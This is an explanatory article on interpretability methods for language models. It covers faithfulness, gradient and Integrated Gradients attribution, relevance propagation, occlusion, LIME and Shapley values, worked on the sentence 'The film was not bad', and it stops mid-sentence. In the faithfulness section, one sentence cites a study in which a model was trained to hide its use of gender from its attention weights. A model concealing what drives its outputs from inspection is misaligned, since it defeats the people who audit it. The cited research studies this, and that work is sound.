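# How language model predictions are explained: input attribution, examples, internal structure and self-explanation

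## What there is to explain in a language model's prediction

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and with some adaptation it can also sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Anyone who has the model's weights can follow the arithmetic exactly, but billions of multiplications don't give a person a usable explanation of the prediction. The field that tries to provide such explanations is called explainability or interpretability, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) lists what people want from it: catching models that exploit accidental patterns in their training data, finding and fixing other faults, and helping people in fields such as medicine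 or law decide when to trust an output.

Suppose a model labels the sentence "The film was not bad" as positive. No word in the sentence is positive. "Bad" is negative, "not" expresses no opinion, and the label depends on how the two combine. This makes the sentence a small but fairly difficult test for any method of showing where a label came from.

### From five words to a label

Modern large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The words in "The film was not bad" are common enough that each will typically be one token. The model uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds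 or thousands of numbers adjusted during training.

From there on, each of the five positions has its own vector (a list of numbers), and each layer of the network adds to it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still like because it is tiny, has 12 layers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole account on this running sum, which the field calls the residual stream.

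An attention block consists of several attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At the position of "bad", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at all positions up to and including its own. That yields one raw score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With invented scores of 2, 0, 0, 3 and 1 for "The", "film", "was", "not" and "bad", the shares come to about 0.23, 0.03, 0.03, 0.62 and 0.08. These are the attention weights. The head then adds the following to the running sum at "bad":

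output at position *i* = sum over all *j* ≤ *i* of (attention weight from *i* to *j*) × (vector at *j*) × (the head's own matrix)

The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrix determines what is carried over, so a position with a large weight can still contribute very little. The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that GPT-type models use information only from the current and earlier positions. At "not", the model has no access to "bad" yet, so it can combine the two words only at "bad" or later.

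The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and typically consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position and passes it through a nonlinear function, which gives the neuron's activation. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the running sum. Some neurons respond to very specific patterns. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found one in GPT-2 small that activates strongly on the word "but" when it follows "not bad".

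After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, the raw scores. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of adapting a model to a task, which produce different kinds of logits. In fine-tuning, developers add a new output layer with one logit per class and train the model further on labelled reviews. In prompting, they leave the model unchanged and phrase the task as text to continue. Tigges and colleagues did this with a template ending in "Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token.

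Suppose the logits are 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative (invented numbers again). Softmax over the two gives e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82 for positive. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters, here 1.5. Because the model reaches the logits by adding its components' outputs together, the gap can be split into a contribution from each component. The embedding at the final position might contribute +0.1, an attention head that carries over "bad" by itself −0.6, the feed-forward blocks +0.8, and an attention head that carries over "not bad" as a unit +1.2. The model also applies a rescaling step (layer normalisation) just before the logits, so the sum is exact only if the size of that rescaling is treated as fixed. The sum also includes only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 changes the input to every later block, and the sum doesn't count that effect as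 part of the head's contribution.

Two studies of GPT-2 examined how the model handles negated phrases such as "not bad". Tigges and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small's vectors that runs from negative to positive sentiment, and tracked it at negated words in 27 examples such as "You never fail". Between the first and the tenth layer, the value at the negated word changed from one sentiment to the other in 78 to 100 percent of the cases, depending on how they had located the direction. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, copied internal values from one run of the model into another, layer by layer, to see where context changes the outcome. Negation took effect mainly in the last four of the twelve layers, although it had been expected to do so in the middle layers.

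In larger models, the middle layers matter more. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama, the presence of "not" could be read almost perfectly at the position of the negated word by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then passed on a representation of the whole phrase, which for "not gas" promoted "solid". Llama preferred the right answer on 95.2 percent of the plain prompts but only 50.5 percent of the negated ones, because attention in later layers promoted the answer that would have fitted without "not". Disabling that attention raised the second figure to 67.8 percent. These prompts were about categories, and film reviews may work differently. Still, a model that gets "not bad" right may well contain parts that push towards the wrong label, and an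 explanation that lists only what helped would leave them out.

### One output or many

Explaining a classifier's prediction means explaining a single number, which can be the logit for "positive", its probability or the gap to "negative". An explainer should state which. Once that is chosen, the question is what in the input, the training or the network made the number as high as it is.

Generated text has no such number. A generator produces one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor for each of its tokens:

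p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

When a model summarizes the review as "The reviewer liked it", it predicts each token separately, and each prediction has its own logits and its own possible explanation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, adds that each generated token is first an output and then an input. When the model computes "liked", it conditions on the words "The reviewer", which it generated itself. One can ask why "liked" came next, given everything before it, or what in the review led to the whole sentence. These questions can have different answers, so choosing between them is part of the method for explaining generated text.

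### Four questions about the same prediction

The question "Why did the model predict positive?" is vague even for a classifier. Researchers have replaced it with several more exact questions, and explanation methods differ mostly in which of these they are meant to answer. Zhao and colleagues sort explanations of single predictions into attribution to input features, attention, examples and natural language. Lyu and colleagues use five families, grouped by technique. Sorting by question gives groups similar to those of Zhao and colleagues, with attention as one case of looking inside the model.

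Input attribution gives each token a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. In an invented example, the tokens in "The film was not bad" score +1.4 for "not", +0.2 for "bad" and almost nothing for the rest. The score for "not" is easy to defend, since without it the sentence reads "The film was bad". The score for "bad" is harder to defend, because the word by itself counts against a positive label, but without it "not" has nothing to reverse. Different methods can therefore score "bad" differently without any of them being wrong.

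A prediction can also be explained with other texts. One may be a training review, such as "not bad at all", whose vector inside the model is close to that of the input sentence. Another may be a training review whose absence would have lowered the logit, but this causal claim is much harder to establish than similarity. A third may be a counterfactual, which is a minimally changed input with a different label, such as the same sentence without "not".

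An explanation can identify the internal parts of the model that produced the prediction. These may be attention weights, neurons or a circuit, which is a small set of connected units. For the phrase "not bad", for example, one attention head might bring information about "not" to the position of "bad", and certain neurons might then turn the pair into something positive.

A user can ask the model to explain its prediction, and the model may write that "not bad" is a common understatement for approval. Such a self-explanation requires no access to weights or training data, which is why it is the only kind most users will ever see. It is also generated text, so it consists of further predictions that someone might want explained.

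A score for the word "not" and a finding about an attention head are answers to different questions, so they do not conflict. Two attribution methods may well conflict if they give the word "bad" opposite signs when scoring the same output.

The explanations so far concern a model's prediction for one sentence. Lyu and colleagues call such explanations local, and call those that describe how a model works across all its inputs global. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes explaining a single generation from explaining a whole model. Even if GPT-2 has a sentiment direction, that direction may not have produced a particular label. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model does not always use what it knows, and cite an experiment in which language models encoded tense and number although neither had any bearing on the labels. Testing whether a model uses a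 feature requires an intervention. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction (removed its contribution), the classification of film reviews lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction on average, but it does not show whether the direction produced the label for any one review.

All four questions also take the model as given. The methods that address them are mostly post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a finished model that wasn't designed to be understood. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few weights. Suppose a linear sentiment model gives "bad" a weight of −1.5 and "not" a weight of −0.2. It wrongly scores "The film was not bad" as negative, at −1.7, and anyone can see from the weights why. Giving the pair "not bad" its own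 weight of +2.5 raises the score to +0.8. The weights explain each prediction completely, but someone has to provide for every such pair, and language has a great many. Researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies on both sides.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between plausibility and faithfulness, two existing terms for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Earlier papers often confused the two or did not state which one they had measured.

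An invented example shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. By accident, most of the positive reviews in a classifier's training data begin with "The", and the classifier labels "The film was not bad" positive almost entirely because of that first word. A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces the explanation that "not bad" is a typical understatement for approval. Readers would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful because the phrase had almost no effect on the label. An attribution method gives "The" a score of +1.4 and the other words almost zero. These scores are faithful, but most readers would find them implausible and conclude that the method is broken.

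Outside an invented case, people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment model whose explanation highlights words like "the" and "a". Either the model really does rely on those words, or it works sensibly and the explanation misrepresents it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also reject testing faithfulness by checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations. Their counterexample is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model works.

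The mismatch causes practical problems. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the convincing explanation shown with it gives the model's actual reasons. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained a model to put hardly any attention on "he" and "she" while it still used gender, so its attention weights did not reveal that use. For self-explanations, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found a model's account persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. The paper also notes that a wrong prediction can come with a perfectly faithful explanation, since an explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

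"Faithful" has another meaning in work on invented facts in generated text, where it often describes an output that stays true to what the user supplied, such as a summary that adds nothing to its source. A summary can be faithful in this sense even if the model's account of how it wrote the summary is false. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers regularly confuse the two meanings.

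The definition does not settle what counts as the model's process, or when two processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on mostly unstated assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, and sorting algorithms are a counterexample, since many of them put a list in the same order by quite different steps. Another assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which must hold for a score per word to be meaningful. It fails for a phrase like "not bad", where "not" changes what "bad" contributes.

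*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still cites Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper for the definition of faithfulness. It describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only measure proxies for it, and the results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected something like this, because any explanation short enough to read leaves things out. Every method will therefore mislead on some inputs, and a search for counterexamples will always succeed. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether a counterexample exists. A method might be good enough for explaining sentiment predictions on film reviews but useless for explaining answers to questions.

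## Scoring words with gradients and relevance propagation

To find out how much "not" contributed to the positive label of "The film was not bad", one could change its embedding very slightly and see how far the logit moves. The embedding is a list of numbers, so it can be changed by small amounts, unlike the word itself. The gradient of the logit gives the rate at which the logit changes as each of those numbers increases and everything else stays the same. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients by working backwards from the output, so a single backward pass yields them for every token.

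The gradient contains thousands of numbers for each token, but a reader wants a single score. The simplest score is the gradient vector's length (its norm), the square root of the sum of the squares. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues proved in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) that this length measures how far a tiny shift of the token's embedding in the most effective direction can move the output. A length is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token counts for or against the label.

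Gradient times input gives each word a signed score by multiplying each number in its gradient by the corresponding number in its embedding and adding the products. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "not" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3), while "bad" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (−0.6, 0.2). By gradient length, "bad" ranks slightly higher, at 0.63 to 0.58. Gradient times input gives 1.0 − 0.3 = +0.7 for "not" and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 for "bad". The multiplication comes from linear models, where weight times input is exactly what an input adds to the output. A language model is not linear, and its gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes around the actual input.

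Gradients take little compute, so people still build on them. Liu and colleagues compute the gradient norm for three outputs: the logit of one chosen word, the whole distribution over next words, and the model's confidence. In Llama-3.2, they traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". When they tested the scores by removing tokens, the versions for the whole distribution and for confidence beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

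Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that a gradient can miss a contribution entirely. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This is called saturation. Something similar can happen in a review with five enthusiastic words. If the classifier's confidence is already near its maximum, weakening any one of the words barely changes the output, so all five may get scores near zero.

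### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline to the input instead of only at the end. Call the input x, the baseline x′ and the model's output F. Let α run from 0 to 1 and move every number in the input along a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change along the way:

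F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The chain rule splits that rate of change into a sum with one term per input number, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating each term separately gives the score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the number's change from its baseline value, times the average slope along the path. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. The scores are parts of one integral, so they add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

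Without completeness, scores can add up to more than the change in the output. For example, the function f = x₁ × x₂ rises from 0 to 6 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3). At the input, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. These scores sum to 12, twice the actual change. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The gradient for x₁ rises evenly from 0 to 3, so it averages 1.5, and the gradient for x₂ averages 1. The scores are therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which sum to 6.

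Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to justify their method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, they require that an input that doesn't affect the function gets a score of zero, and that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores (implementation invariance). They also require linearity, meaning that if the final output is a weighted sum of two models' outputs, each input's score should be the same weighted sum of its scores for the two models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) motivates this requirement with the example of combining models' outputs by voting. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy all four axioms. Among these methods, only Integrated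 Gradients always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

The scores depend on the path. In the product example, raising x₁ first adds nothing, because x₂ is still 0, and raising x₂ afterwards adds 6. The resulting scores of 0 and 6 are just as complete as 3 and 3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice of a straight line still rests on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues concede something similar. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, their method credits x₁ with the whole output of 1 at (1, 3), while averaging over the two orders of switching the inputs on credits each input with one half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

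Nobody can integrate a language model exactly, so in practice one averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 10 points, the two scores in the product example are each 3.3, and their total is 10 percent too high; with 100 points, it is 1 percent too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 percent, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, one can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output. But passing this check only shows that the arithmetic is accurate. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) went from 50 points to 250 on BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in masked words. The error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055, while the scores were hardly any better at identifying the words that mattered.

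### Baselines and the path between words

If the baseline in the product example is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the output changes by 5, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The two scores were equal with the (0, 0) baseline, and only the baseline has changed. Every such score is relative to a baseline, so an explanation that doesn't state its baseline is incomplete.

A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which are not a valid input, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Other researchers use the padding token that fills up short inputs. Enguehard objects that models never learn a meaning for padding, so its embedding could happen to be close to some words and far from others. BERT's mask token is a better candidate because BERT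 learned to treat it as a gap, and Integrated Gradients improved greatly when Enguehard used it. GPT-type models have no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this favors diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens at every position and so learn a representation of missing information.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging the scores over many, typically drawn from the training data. The average is more stable, but it compares the input with a typical text instead of with an absence of text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes another problem with baselines. If the path from the baseline to the input stays within a flat region, every score is zero. These scores are correct because the output didn't change, but they don't help someone who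 wants to know what the model responds to.

A further difficulty lies between the endpoints. Halfway from the padding token to "not" is a list of numbers that belongs to no word, and the model never met anything like it in training. Its gradient there may have little to do with how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points lie from the nearest real word and built a path that keeps closer to the vocabulary. Starting at the input word, their method picks a nearby word as an anchor and adjusts those of its numbers that do not lie between the input and the baseline. It then repeats the step from the anchor. For one small model, the average distance to a real word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. The new scores beat Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations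 of model and dataset. (*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) keeps the evenly spaced points of the straight line and looks for real words near each of them.)

But the explanation for that success may be wrong. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, plain Integrated Gradients performed best in all nine combinations on one of the main measures, the drop in the predicted label's log-probability after masking the top-scored words. Starting from a sensible baseline seems to matter more than staying near real words.

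Enguehard worries that because Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. The sequential version keeps "The film was … bad" fixed and moves only "not" from the mask token to its real embedding. It then does the same for each other word. This changes what completeness means. The numbers for "not" now add up to the difference between the model's output for the full sentence and its output with "not" masked, but the scores of all the words no longer add up to anything in particular. In the product example, the two scores would again be 6 and 6.

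Before the final rescaling, the sequential score for "not" equals the drop in output from masking it. One extra run of the model gives that drop directly, so the integral is unnecessary if one only wants a score per word. Sequential Integrated Gradients did better than the original method in most of Enguehard's tests, but those tests worked by masking words, which favours a score that measures the effect of masking. The method is also slow, because with a fixed number of points the computation grows with the number of words. Scoring 2,000 film reviews took about five days for BERT.

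### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no path. It starts with the logit and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every input number has a share. The guiding principle is conservation: the shares in each layer should add up to the same total as in the layer above. Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 received +3 from one input and −1 from another, so that its sum was 2 (invented numbers). The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion:

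relevance passed to an input = (that input's contribution ÷ sum of all contributions) × relevance of the neuron

If two inputs contribute +3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 4, they get 3/2 × 4 = 6 and −1/2 × 4 = −2, which add up to 4. If the contributions had been +3 and −2.9, the sum would have been 0.1 and the shares 120 and −116. The usual version adds a small number, ε, to the sum to limit the shares when contributions nearly cancel. An input that feeds several neurons gets the sum of the shares it receives from them. A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes all its relevance to that input.

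Transformers contain operations that these rules don't cover. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, and gradient times input is near zero however important the vector is. Treating the divisor as a fixed number solves this by letting relevance pass straight through.

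An attention head multiplies attention weights by the vectors it reads, and the weights also depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* treats the weights as fixed and sends all relevance through the vectors. Then a word gets no credit for directing a head's attention, only for the information that the head picks up. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to credit both. Their rules work backwards through the head as follows:

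1. For each product of an attention weight and a number in a vector, half the relevance goes to the weight and half to the vector.
2. The weights' half passes back through softmax to the raw attention scores. A raw score x with attention weight s and relevance R receives x × (R − s × the total relevance of all the weights).
3. Each raw score comes from multiplying two further vectors, known as the query and the key, so its relevance splits in half again.

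Relevance isn't fully conserved when it is passed back through softmax. For example, raw scores of 1 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the relevance arriving at those weights is 1 and 0, the rule passes back 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and 0. The missing 0.73 goes to a constant term that belongs to no input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives out attention even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output isn't due to the input. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions also lose relevance because they assign none to the signals that encode each token's position, even though word order affects the meaning of a phrase like "not bad".

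Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 2 7B by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the gap between the effects. A larger gap is better. On film reviews, the gap was 0.12 for gradient times input, 1.23 for Integrated Gradients, 1.72 for LRP with fixed attention weights and 2.50 for AttnLRP. The order was the same for next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with the effect of deleting each word separately and reached a different ranking. On BERT, LRP with fixed attention weights matched that effect better than AttnLRP did, and fixing the weights helped most in the middle and late layers. The two tests favor different rules, so it is hard to call either one simply more faithful.

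The scores from the half-and-half rule also depend on how a programmer groups a calculation, as You and colleagues found. Suppose y = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, so y is 24. If the network computes (x₁ × x₂) first, x₃ gets half the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes (x₂ × x₃) first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8, 8 and 8 either way.

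LRP is laborious to apply to a new architecture because each operation needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to the elementary operations that the software records during a run, rather than to layer types, so a new architecture should not require new rules.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Changing the model slightly and then taking an ordinary gradient reproduces much of LRP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this by freezing nonlinear factors at their values for the given input. These factors are the divisors in normalisation, the attention weights and part of each activation function. For example, the common activation function SiLU multiplies x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, because the factor also grows with x, so gradient times input gives 2.18,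 which is more than the output. With the factor frozen, the gradient is 0.88 and the product is 1.76, which matches the output. Where two parts of the network are multiplied together, RelP halves the gradient, so the scores in the example f = x₁ × x₂ fall from 6 and 6 to 3 and 3.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed RelP to score a model's internal components. It estimates how the output would change if a component's activation were replaced with the one from a run on a second prompt, without making the replacement for every component. Their 100 pairs of prompts followed patterns such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [place], [B] gave a [object] to [A]", with the names swapped in the second prompt. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, predictions from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP. The difference was smaller for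 attention heads, and the tasks were short templates with a single word to predict. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where it did better than Integrated Gradients while using a tenth as many backward passes.

The costs of explaining one output compare as follows, for a text of N words and a path of *m* points.

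| Method | Runs of the model | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | the output only if the model is linear, without constant terms |
| Integrated Gradients | *m* forward, *m* backward | the change in output from the baseline |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | N × *m* of each | for each word separately, the effect of masking it |
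| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | the output, less what constant terms absorb |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | with a zero baseline, the output, in each layer |

For a 25-word sentence and 50 points, the sequential method needs 1,250 backward passes, while AttnLRP needs one. AttnLRP can also use a second forward pass to save memory. All these methods require access to the model's weights.

### What the scores contain

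A gradient norm measures how sensitive a prediction is to a word, while the other scores measure how much the word contributes relative to a baseline, which may be an implicit zero. Both can help find faults in a model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" scored highly for numeric answers, as it should. But the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of an accident in the training data.

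The scores don't show how words work together. For example, the functions f = x₁ × x₂ and g = 1.5x₁ + x₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 3 in both. But if x₁ drops to 0, f falls to 0 and g only to 3. The scores are the same even though in f each input's effect depends on the other, roughly as with "not" and "bad". Sundararajan and colleagues said that they had not addressed interactions or "the logic employed by the network".

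Scoring pairs of words recovers some of what single-word scores miss. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) used a version of LRP to explain models that judge how similar two sentences are. It scores every pair made up of one word from each sentence. To test it, they trained a BERT model to count matching nouns, so they knew which pairs should matter. The pair scores had an average similarity of 0.81 to the right answer, compared with 0.62 for a method based on plain second derivatives. The LRP method needs two backward passes for every number in the sentence's vector, which typically has hundreds, and its table of scores grows with the product of the sentences' lengths.

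Implementation invariance is in tension with the idea that a faithful explanation reflects the process behind an output. Integrated Gradients must give identical scores to two networks that compute the same function by different steps, so its scores cannot show which steps a network took. LRP can give the two networks different scores, but the example with 24 shows that the difference may come only from where the brackets are placed.

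## Scoring words by removing them: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Gradients and relevance propagation require the model's weights, but occlusion, or leave-one-out, only requires running the model. It removes one word at a time, and a word's score is the output for the full text minus the output for the text without that word. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs.

To try this on "The film was not bad", keep "The film was" in place and treat "not" and "bad" as the two input features. The output is the gap between the positive and negative logits, with these invented values:

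| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| both | +2 |

Removing "not" from the full sentence takes the output from +2 to −3, so "not" scores 5. Removing "bad" takes it from +2 to −1, so "bad" scores 3. Positive scores are reasonable for both words, because the label depends on both. But the scores add up to 8, while the two words together raise the output by only 2.

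Occlusion can also give words too little credit. Suppose that in "a superb, brilliant film" either adjective alone is enough for an output of 2. The output stays at 2 when either one is removed, so both score zero. This happens because occlusion tests each word in a single context, with all the other words present.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed testing words in many contexts at once. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For text it works as follows:

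1. Represent each altered version of the text as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is missing.
2. Generate thousands of versions. For each, draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on every version and record its output.
4. Give each version the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
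5. Select at most K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model to those K words, minimising the sum of weight × (model's output − linear model's output)².

The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The running example has only four versions, so it needs no sampling. Suppose the full sentence has weight 1, the versions with one word missing have weight 0.5, and the version with both words missing has weight 0.1. The best fit is −4, plus 3.8 if "not" is present, plus 1.8 if "bad" is present. This fit gives 1.6 for the full sentence, where the model's output is 2, and −4 for the version missing both words, where the model's output is 0.

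With equal weights, the coefficients would be 2 and 0. As the weight of the version without either word shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 5 and 3, the occlusion scores. The user's choice of σ therefore determines whether "bad" counts in favour of the positive label or has no effect.

No linear model can fit all four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit: if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled versions and showing it to the user. LIME's scores can also change between runs, because each run samples different versions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

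To check LIME against known answers, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews that used at most ten input features for any one review. LIME found over 90 percent of those features. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. However, the classifiers were very simple, and half of them were linear.

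LIME also helped find a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. It traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Each participant receives the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. In a text, the participants are words, and a word joins when it is put back. If "not" is put back first, it changes the output from 0 to −1, and "bad" then adds 3. If "bad" is put back first, it changes the output from 0 to −3, and "not" then adds 5. The Shapley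 value of "not" is therefore (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and that of "bad" is (−3 + 3)/2 = 0.

With n words there are n! orders, and the formula groups together those in which the same words precede word *i*:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without *i* of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before *i*.

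Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and four other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one score per input feature. They proved that only Shapley values fit this form and also have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output. This is completeness, with the output for an empty text as the baseline value.
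- Missingness: an input feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

The LIME fit above violates local accuracy, because it comes to 1.6 for a sentence whose output is 2. Lundberg and Lee called their scores SHAP values (for Shapley additive explanations) and found that LIME's own procedure can estimate them if one changes the weights. In this version, Kernel SHAP, a text with k of its n words present gets the weight

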